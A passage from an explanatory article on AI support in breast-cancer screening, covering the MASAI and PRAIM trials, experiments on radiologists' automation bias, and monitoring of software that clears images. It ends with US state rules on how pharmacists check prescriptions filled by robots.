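AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been larger by the next screening, and finding them early may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, most of them small and without spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers that most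 often lead to unnecessary treatment. The next screening round will give better evidence of which kind was more common, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

### Why MASAI does not measure how well radiologists catch AI errors

The two groups in MASAI differed in several ways. In the AI group, readers knew the risk score, saw marks on some images, had instructions to recall most women with the top 1% of risk scores, and read most images alone. This arrangement as a whole worked at least as well as double reading. The trial had no group in which readers saw scores without marks, and none in which they read alone without AI, so its results don't show which part of the arrangement helped.

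No one planted errors in the software's output to see whether radiologists would notice them. If the software gives a visible cancer a score of 4 and the radiologist also misses it, it is counted as an interval cancer, along with cancers that no one could have seen and cancers that did not yet exist. If the radiologist catches it, it is counted as a detected cancer, along with those the software had circled. Radiologists may not have been correcting the software even when they found the six cancers among the lowest scores, because they also recalled women who reported a symptom such as a lump.

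If the software made few serious errors, the overall result could be excellent even if radiologists were poor at catching them. The reverse is also possible. A hospital that adopts the same arrangement with a weaker program can't assume that its radiologists will make up the difference. The researchers list other reasons for caution. They used one AI program, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers, in a country that recalls few women. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

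### A second look after a negative reading

Software can also withhold its findings until the radiologist has decided. This was one of two functions of Vara, a program that 12 German screening sites used in the PRAIM study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Several members of the research team work for Vara's maker.

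In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman if the suspicion remains. Within this procedure, the AI system Vara tagged just over half of the mammograms as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the tag before opening the images. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert only if the radiologist called one of these normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The remaining mammograms had neither a tag nor an alert.

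Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software found 3,959 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, because they had already called the other images suspicious. They accepted 1,077 and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts seen. Most monitors find a real problem behind a much smaller share of their alarms, and the higher rate here probably helps radiologists keep paying attention to alerts. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on images with an alert, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal.

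Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have found some of them. The researchers do not yet know how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had correctly marked a cancer. Two to three years of follow-up will reveal any that did.

Instead of alerting the same reader, AI can send an image for a separate review. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used AI as an extra reader after two radiologists had finished. Cases it flagged went to an additional arbitration review, which could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Every image still gets at least as much human attention as before, but the radiologists have more work.

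### What happens when readers choose

MASAI randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to open it in Vara's viewer or their usual one. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used Vara.

Some radiologists preferred Vara for images tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the others, partly because the usual viewer could enlarge all four views at once, which Vara could not do until partway through the study. As a result, 59.4% of the AI group's mammograms had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore contained more of the women likely to have cancer, and a simple comparison of the two groups would make AI look less useful than it was. Radiologists also differed in how many women they recalled and how often they used Vara, which could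 distort the comparison in either direction.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability, p, that it would end up in the AI group, given who read it and what the software predicted. Each mammogram in the AI group then counted as 1 − p, and each in the control group as p. Suppose a pair of radiologists used Vara for 80 of 100 images tagged normal and for 40 of 100 others. The weights give:

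| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| Other | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 60 × 0.4 = 24 |

Before weighting, two-thirds of this pair's AI group had the normal tag, but only a quarter of their control group did. After weighting, the mix is the same in both. In the real data, the correction changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
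|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The correction changes the recall result even more, from a rate 16% higher with AI to one 2.5% lower.

Weighting can only balance what the researchers measured. If a radiologist noticed something odd in an image and switched viewers because of it, and the software's prediction did not reflect that oddity, the two groups would still differ. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by repeating the analysis with a fake intervention, which should have no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias of several percent. Such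 a bias would be unlikely to explain the whole increase in detection, and MASAI found a similar increase with random assignment, so the gain is probably real. The evidence that recalls did not rise is weaker in PRAIM than in MASAI.

PRAIM has the advantage of variety, since it covered 119 radiologists, machines from five manufacturers and ten software updates. It also shows what happened when busy readers could ignore the tool. Hospitals that buy such software should expect some of their staff to ignore it too.

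### Reports without a reader

Once software can reliably identify normal mammograms, a screening programme might consider full automation, in which the software issues normal results without a radiologist reading the images. Some proposals replace only one of the two radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues describe, found that one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

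In PRAIM's AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Readers sent 8,032 of them for discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. If nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, 1,885 healthy women would have avoided a recall, and 20 women with cancer would have gone home with a normal result. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would together spend about 168 hours on these images for each cancer they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a programme that left all such images unread would still detect 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

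That comparison can mislead, because the gain comes entirely from the images that people still read with AI support. A programme could have this gain without missing the 20 cancers if people also read the normal images. It makes more sense to compare reading the normal images with spending the same hours on something else, such as shortening waits for women who need further tests.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* describes a prospective trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in which, unlike in a simulation, the software itself issued results. It labelled low-risk mammograms normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This arrangement reduced the workload and raised cancer detection, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.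 The trial's paired design put the same mammograms through both arrangements, which lets researchers see which cancers human readers find among the images the software would have cleared.

Software for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist has been approved sooner than the mammography trials might suggest. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays without abnormalities by itself and leaves the others to radiologists. In the United States, none of the radiology device categories listed in July 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had a title describing software that reports by itself. One category, 892.2070, rules out replacing the radiologist's review, though a manufacturer could still apply outside the existing categories.

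In a 2020 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America doubted that the agency could ensure the safety of autonomous software without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Trials have since provided some of that testing for mammograms, but the researchers who ran them are also more cautious about removing the radiologist than about adding AI. Lång and colleagues wrote in 2023 that having a radiologist make the final decision meets established legal requirements, while using AI as a standalone reader was still legally and ethically uncertain. Eisemann and colleagues want AI included in screening guidelines urgently, but ask that guidelines define where it may replace human double reading, after assessing the risks and the law.

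Surveillance is the harder of the two demands to meet. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's mammography software in England's National Health Service, shows why. On 115,973 old mammograms, the software detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But when the researchers connected the software to 12 working sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed from the old ones. Radiologists who read the images alongside the software might notice a change in what it flagged. If the software cleared images by itself, a wrong threshold could lead to women being wrongly cleared for weeks before anyone knew.

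Someone would then have to monitor the system as a whole instead of individual images. Reading a random sample of the cleared images would reveal little about missed cancers, because at the rate in PRAIM, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 12% chance of including even one cancer that readers could find. Counting how many images the software clears each day would reveal a shifted threshold much sooner. To learn which cancers the software misses when the threshold is correct, the programme would have to trace each interval cancer back to the image the software had cleared, and those diagnoses can take up to two years.

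## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

Image-reading software can mislead a radiologist in two ways. In a commission error, the software marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman for tests. In an omission error, the software leaves a cancer unmarked and a radiologist who might have found it without the software passes the image as normal.

### The 2023 experiment with planted ratings

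In the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from benign to probable cancer. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

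| Readers | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the other two but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a rating that was too high.

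These figures don't show how much harm the wrong ratings did, because every reader had advice on every case. Someone who would get 65% right alone might reach 80% with good advice and fall to 45% with bad advice, so the gap in the table includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. If a radiologist rates a mammogram 2 instead of 1, the woman still gets a benign result.

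Wrong advice from people has the same effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

### Wrong ratings and false marks

A newer experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used a real program and smaller errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first alone, then with the AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the software. Filippo Pesapane's team secretly moved 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. Radiologists who saw an altered rating before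 deciding followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). The least experienced pair did so in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%, but the difference means little with only two readers in each group.

Radiologists followed the AI's wrong ratings about a third of the time, well below what Dratsch's figures might suggest. The two experiments involved different errors and used different measures, so neither gives a general rate.

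A mark on the image may be easier to resist than a rating, because the reader can inspect the marked spot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely flagged harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

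In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of a radiologist overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI program as when it came from another radiologist. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women's mammograms, and each could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was one of five radiologists for a random half of the cases and the AI program, whose maker was involved in the study, for the other half.

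This mostly reflected the AI's many false alarms. The program alone had a specificity of 71.5%, against an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. The second readers knew its general performance, so they had good reason to doubt its marks. But their scrutiny did not make up for its errors, and final accuracy was 80.8% after an AI first reading, compared with 85.0% after a human one.

Second readers also corrected false alarms more often than misses. Across both kinds of first reader, they rejected 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

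### When the software marks nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, directly tested what happens when an AI program fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from a commercial AI program. The researchers chose the mammograms to include 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked.

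For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. But on the mammograms the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these healthy women than they had without AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI program showed three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. The program showed a mark wherever its suspicion score was at least 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman when they read alone, but only two would have with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

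Rereading the same cases might also have caused part of the change. Readers became less willing to recall women in both groups, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI. But rereading alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points.

The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched slightly less with AI. On cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the fixation rate fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked directly at the cancer but dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

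Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared how 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. They took about 30 seconds per mammogram either way (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), but with AI they spent more of that time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). This helps when the cancer is in a flagged area, but could cause harm when it is elsewhere, because the radiologist has spent less time looking there.

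Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists double-read a larger set of mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Half the women had cancer. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% with AI, so the readers missed some cancers they had found without it, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In signal detection terms, these rates give a d′ of about 1.3 without AI and 1.8 with it, and a criterion that moved from −0.2 to 0.2. This means the readers became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue but more reluctant to call anything cancer.

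### Good advice that radiologists discount

Radiologists may also dismiss correct findings by the software. In Sossavi's experiment, second readers dismissed 13 AI marks on cancers, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, but none of the marks that a human first reader had placed on cancers.

Something similar happened in the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, where an AI program worked as a third reader beside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. Some of this difference is reasonable. When only the AI flagged a woman, two radiologists had already judged her mammogram normal, whereas a flag from one radiologist had only one colleague against it. The researchers nevertheless thought that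 the behaviour might reduce the benefit of AI in screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment by economists and computer scientists on why good advice fails to help. They paid 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

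The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their judgements.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own impression even though both were based on the same X-ray.

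An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a hazy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The software then gives a warning that is also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the warning is based on something the radiologist didn't use, the odds should rise fourfold again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. If it is based on the same patch, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who always treats the warning as new evidence, but gives it half its weight, will double the odds (√4 = 2) to 8 to 9, or 47%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

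Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist use the AI. However, the calculation is based on one type of image, one algorithm from 2019, and radiologists who saw only probabilities, with no marks showing what the software had reacted to. The mammography trials, which used other arrangements, had more encouraging results.

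AI assistance also affects individual radiologists differently, which an average does not show. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists' readings for 15 chest X-ray tasks. AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and increased another's by 1.3. Much of the team also worked on Agarwal's paper, so the two papers are not independent.

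Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI predicted which radiologists would benefit from its advice. This doesn't contradict Dratsch, who measured how radiologists responded to wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was mostly right.

Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, and found that weaker readers did not gain more than stronger ones. Using the same cases for both measurements would have made weaker readers appear to gain more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of images without AI will probably do better on the same images next time, whether or not the AI helps. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the software on realistic cases before deciding who should use it.

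The size of the AI's own error better predicted how its help affected radiologists' accuracy. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, their error grew by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were rare, with 371 predictions against 176,130 in the accurate group. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, which seems to conflict with the mammography results. But Yu and colleagues measured errors in probability, mostly for conditions the patient didn't have, and they warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from the pattern.

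### Why a clinic may do better or worse

The researchers included many errors in these test sets because they would otherwise have needed thousands of images to observe even a few. Dratsch and Pesapane made 30% of the ratings in their main sets wrong, and the AI was wrong on almost half of Taib's cases. Wrong advice will be much rarer in a clinic that uses good software, so the total harm will be smaller than these results suggest.

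Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and the software leaves 60 of the cancers unmarked. If radiologists' sensitivity on those 60 fell from 71% to 39%, as it did for Taib's readers, they would miss about 19 more of them. The software would offset this loss if it raised their sensitivity on the other 540 by about four percentage points.

Each error that does occur might do more harm in the clinic than in the laboratory. A reader who sees a wrong rating every few cases may become suspicious, but a radiologist whose software has been right for months has little reason to be. Cancer is also much rarer in the clinic. Al-Bazzaz's readers found 81% of the cancers without AI when half the cases were cancers, while the radiologists who originally screened the same women had found 61%. A reader who already expects a normal image has a further reason to move on when the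 software leaves it unmarked.

Other differences between the laboratory and the clinic could make the effect larger or smaller. Radiologists in a clinic can compare earlier images and often have a colleague reading the same case, but they also get tired. Taib's readers had used AI very little, and it's unclear whether practice would make them warier or more trusting. The laboratory studies are good evidence that wrong AI output can change a radiologist's decision, but they can't show how many patients this affects.

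### What the countermeasures achieve

In Pesapane's experiment, having radiologists read the image before they saw the AI's rating made almost no difference to how often they followed wrong ratings. Radiologists who had first formed a correct opinion changed it to match a wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), compared with 65 of 180 when the rating came first.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found more resistance. Pathologists who had already made an assessment were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted it, even when the suggestions were correct. Only about 7% of cases showed automation bias in its purest form. Forming an opinion first can therefore make a radiologist less likely to adopt the software's mistakes, but also less likely to accept its corrections.

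Reading the images before opening the AI may help more when the AI fails to mark something than when it gives a wrong rating, because the radiologist has already searched the whole breast. Pesapane's experiment tested wrong ratings, so it provides little evidence about this benefit. For the rule to work, the radiologist has to record an opinion before opening the AI, or the first reading will soon become a quick glance.

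Hiding low scores might reduce false reassurance, but some will remain if the software still shows high scores or marks, because radiologists soon learn that an image with neither has been rated low-risk. To hide that information, a department has to withhold all output until the radiologist has decided, as the safety net in PRAIM did with its alerts.

Taib and colleagues suggest setting the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also caution against increasing the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on images with none to 34 seconds on images with four or more. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold will normally produce more marks unless the software improves.

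Dratsch proposed showing the probability behind each AI output, according to an RSNA press release. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw such probabilities and still did not improve on average. They did worse when the AI was uncertain, so withholding uncertain predictions may be more useful than labeling them. Numbers can also mislead by looking more precise than they are. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of cancer.

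The evidence is better for highlighting the suspect region. With heatmaps, the radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong ratings about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when the rating came first and 17.2% when it came second. However, the heatmap session always came last, when the readers were seeing each mammogram for the third time. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers changed the rating but presumably not the heatmap, so the two might not have matched. When real software makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look more convincing. Software also can't highlight a cancer it has failed to detect.

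Telling radiologists about the AI's weaknesses is easy, but the effect is hard to evaluate. All of Sossavi's second readers received a page on the program's performance and common failures, so the study had no comparison group without that information. It did randomly vary whether they were told that the first reader was an AI or a person, and knowing raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages appear to be shares of all cases, because the paper's counts show that second readers corrected nearly half of the first readers' errors. Yu's radiologists also had training and saw examples of the AI's predictions beforehand, but the AI's large errors still misled them.

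Feedback on missed cases could teach radiologists when to distrust the software. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist assisted by AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own. It is less certain that feedback can teach them to do this. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists they studied improved with practice. In Wolfe's earlier search experiments, short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback increased false alarms as well as detection. In screening, feedback on a missed cancer may arrive two years late, when the radiologist no longer remembers the image. Pesapane's team recommends teaching from cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, which would at least supply examples sooner.

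### What a department can watch

Counting radiologists' disagreements with the AI in each direction gives better warning of problems than measuring overall agreement, because radiologists should usually agree with good software. In PRAIM, readers sent about 5% of the images tagged normal for further discussion. If a department's figure falls month after month while the software and screening population stay the same, its radiologists may have stopped searching those images properly. If they reject a growing share of alerts, they may no longer trust the software, or it may have become worse. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their mind, which over a year would show where the software fails locally.

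Departments can easily collect reading times on low-score images, and radiologists are unlikely to notice gradual changes in their own. The department should compare each radiologist's times with their own earlier ones, since some people are simply fast. A drop in reading time needs a closer look but doesn't prove carelessness, because saving time on normal images is one reason for buying the software. Steady times don't prove careful reading either. In Gommers' study, radiologists took about as long with AI as without it, but looked at different parts of the breast.

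The recall rate can reveal both kinds of error if the department separates it by AI score. More recalls among high-score images, with no more cancers found, suggest that readers are accepting false marks. Fewer recalls among low-score images may mean that readers are relying too heavily on the AI's low scores. These changes could cancel out in the overall rate.

The software may also have changed. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that a program did considerably worse on images from Philips machines than on those from Siemens and GE machines, even with a separate threshold for each make. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, warns in Hall's article that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate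 set of images representative of its own patients.

The most direct evidence comes from reviewing cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result, which requires retrieving the earlier image, the AI's score and marks, and the radiologist's decision. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports such a review of 18 cancers in women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left from a biopsy. The AI had given eight of the earlier mammograms a low score, nine an intermediate score and one an elevated score. Of the ten with intermediate or elevated scores, it had marked the right place in three and a different part of the breast in seven.

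In those three cases, the AI marked the cancer correctly and a radiologist passed the image anyway. In the other 15, the AI gave no useful warning, but a radiologist might have seen the cancer without one. To test this fairly, other radiologists should reread the old images without the AI and mixed with normal ones, because a cancer is much easier to see once someone knows it is there. If they find many of the cancers the AI missed, the department has evidence that its radiologists are relying on the software too much. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 31 interval cancers to review from each year's screening, if they were as common as in MASAI's AI group.

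## What the pharmacist checks when a machine fills the prescription

A pharmacist who doubts what is in a vial can tip out the tablets and compare them with the label in a few seconds, whereas a screening programme may need two years to learn that a radiologist missed a cancer. Even so, several US states let some prescriptions leave the pharmacy without a pharmacist looking at the finished product. Instead, a pharmacist checks what goes into the machine, and the pharmacy tests the machine from time to time. Whether this is as safe as checking each finished prescription depends on which mistakes the machine can make and whether the tests are large enough to find them.

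### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a doctor prescribes 30 tablets of hydroxyzine 25 mg, an antihistamine, and the pharmacy has a robot that counts tablets from storage cells into vials.

1. A technician enters the drug, strength, quantity and directions in the pharmacy's computer.
2. A pharmacist reviews whether the treatment suits the patient.
3. The robot counts 30 tablets from the cell for hydroxyzine 25 mg, which a technician filled from a manufacturer's bottle some days ago.
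4. The robot prints the patient's label and puts it on the vial.
5. Someone does the final check, and the vial goes to the patient.

The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice* lists ten things for the pharmacist to check in the step 2 review, including allergies, interactions with other drugs, whether the dose is reasonable for the patient's age, and signs of misuse. A pharmacist who finds a problem must try to resolve it.

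Wisconsin's final check has three parts. Someone must verify the label, someone must verify the product, and a pharmacist must have completed the review of the therapy. Product verification, the part that machines can most easily take over, means confirming the drug, strength, form and expiry date.

These checks catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | What happens | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
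| The doctor prescribes an unsuitable dose | The pharmacy fills it accurately | The review of the therapy |
| The technician enters the wrong drug | The label and the tablets agree, and both are wrong | Comparing the entry with the prescription |
| The technician fills a cell with the wrong tablets | Every vial from that cell is wrong | Checking the stock, or looking at the tablets |
| A tablet from the previous order stays in the chute | One vial is wrong | Looking at the tablets |

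The second mistake is easy to make because the name hydroxyzine looks like hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug that also comes in 25 mg tablets. If the technician chooses hydralazine, the robot will count hydralazine tablets and print a hydralazine label, and a barcode scan will confirm that the two match. A pharmacist who inspects the vial without going back to the prescription will also find that they match. The pharmacist might catch the mistake when reviewing the therapy, if they wonder why this patient needs a blood-pressure drug.

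Pharmacies' own error records show little about how often the final check catches mistakes. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy defines a dispensing error as a mistake discovered after the patient has taken possession of the wrong drug, strength, form or directions. This excludes mistakes that the pharmacist catches at the counter and those that nobody ever notices. A low error count may therefore reflect accurate filling, careful checking or patients' failure to notice mistakes.

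### The two routes in Texas

Texas gave pharmacies with automated dispensing systems two options for the final check. *Operational Standards* (2017), a Texas State Board of Pharmacy paper on section 291.33 of the state's pharmacy rules, sets out both. Texas has since loosened the requirements on testing and stocking, so the details below are not a guide to a Texas pharmacist's current duties.

On one route, a pharmacist inspected each finished prescription after the machine had completed it. On the other, a pharmacist verified that the machine's bulk stock was correct each time someone refilled it, and checked the data entry of each original or new prescription. Nobody then had to look at the finished vial, as long as the pharmacy met some further conditions:

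- The process had to be fully automatic from the moment the pharmacist released the prescription until a labelled vial was ready for the patient.
- The pharmacy had to test the machine's accuracy before relying on it, and at least monthly afterwards. Pharmacies that inspected every vial had to test only every six months and after any change to the system.
- The system had to record which pharmacist had made each check.

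The first condition makes the second route defensible. If the entry and the stock are both correct and no person touches the prescription in between, only the machine can introduce a new mistake, and the monthly test is meant to find it. Once a technician can pick up a vial and label it by hand, correct stock and a correct entry no longer guarantee a correct vial.

Checking the stock also saves a lot of work. A 500-tablet bottle fills about 16 vials of 30, so one check of the cell replaces 16 inspections. But if the pharmacist accepts the wrong bottle, all 16 vials go out wrong. A pharmacist who inspects each vial has 16 chances to notice the error, and catching one wrong vial is enough to cast doubt on the others from that cell. However, if the wrong tablet looks much like the right one, a pharmacist who accepts it once will probably accept it again.

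Refills are a weakness of the second route. The pharmacist had to check the entry only for an original or new prescription, so an error missed then could be repeated with every refill. The pharmacist still had to review the patient's drugs before dispensing, but that review may not lead anyone to check the original prescription again.

The 2017 paper also describes an automated checking device, which confirms that the right drug and strength carry the right label for the right patient. A pharmacist had to check each original or new order and confirm that the prepackaged drug was correctly packaged and labelled. The device, whose accuracy was tested monthly, could then complete the product check. According to NACDS (2018), the trade association of US chain pharmacies, the Texas board adopted an amendment in May 2018 that lets such devices satisfy the requirement for final product verification.

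### How long a fault can run

If a fault starts at a random moment, it will on average have been running for half the interval between tests when the next test comes. Suppose a robot develops a fault that spoils three vials a day, and the next test finds it:

| Interval between tests | Average time before the next test | Wrong vials by then |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 45 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 |
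| Six months | 91 days | about 270 |

The Louisiana Board of Pharmacy's *Stocking and Restocking; Electronic Product Verification* allows the pharmacist-in-charge of a hospital pharmacy to drop manual checks of drugs that a system selects electronically, if no person intervenes in the selection. A pharmacist must validate the process at the start and review it at least every 90 days.

These figures are the best case, because a test can miss the fault. If the robot fills 300 vials a day, three wrong vials are 1% of its output. A test of 100 vials would include at least one of them about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a test of 20 vials only 18% of the time. Neither the 2017 Texas text nor the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Robotic Distribution Systems* sets a minimum number of items to test, so a pharmacy could comply with either by testing very few. The Oregon text requires quality checks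 of hospital robots at least quarterly, with a pharmacist looking at a random sample to verify the labelling.

Pharmacies therefore have to decide for themselves how many vials to check, and they can base the number on the fault rate they want to detect. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad vial, a pharmacist needs a sample of about three divided by the fault rate. That is about 300 vials if 1% of fills are faulty, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

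### Virginia's robots and hand-picked drugs

Hospitals use another kind of robot, which picks single doses in barcoded packages instead of counting loose tablets. Under the Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Robotic pharmacy systems*, a pharmacy that uses such a robot to serve a hospital or long-term care facility is exempt from the usual requirement that a pharmacist check each finished prescription. The pharmacy must have a written quality assurance plan, and pharmacists must still check two things.

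Pharmacists check that every order staff enter in the computer is accurate and that the therapy is appropriate. They also inspect the label and contents of every drug the pharmacy packages for the robot before anyone loads it. This visual check matters because the robot reads only the barcode. If a technician seals the wrong tablet in a package with a valid barcode, neither the robot nor any scanner between the pharmacy and the bedside will detect the error.

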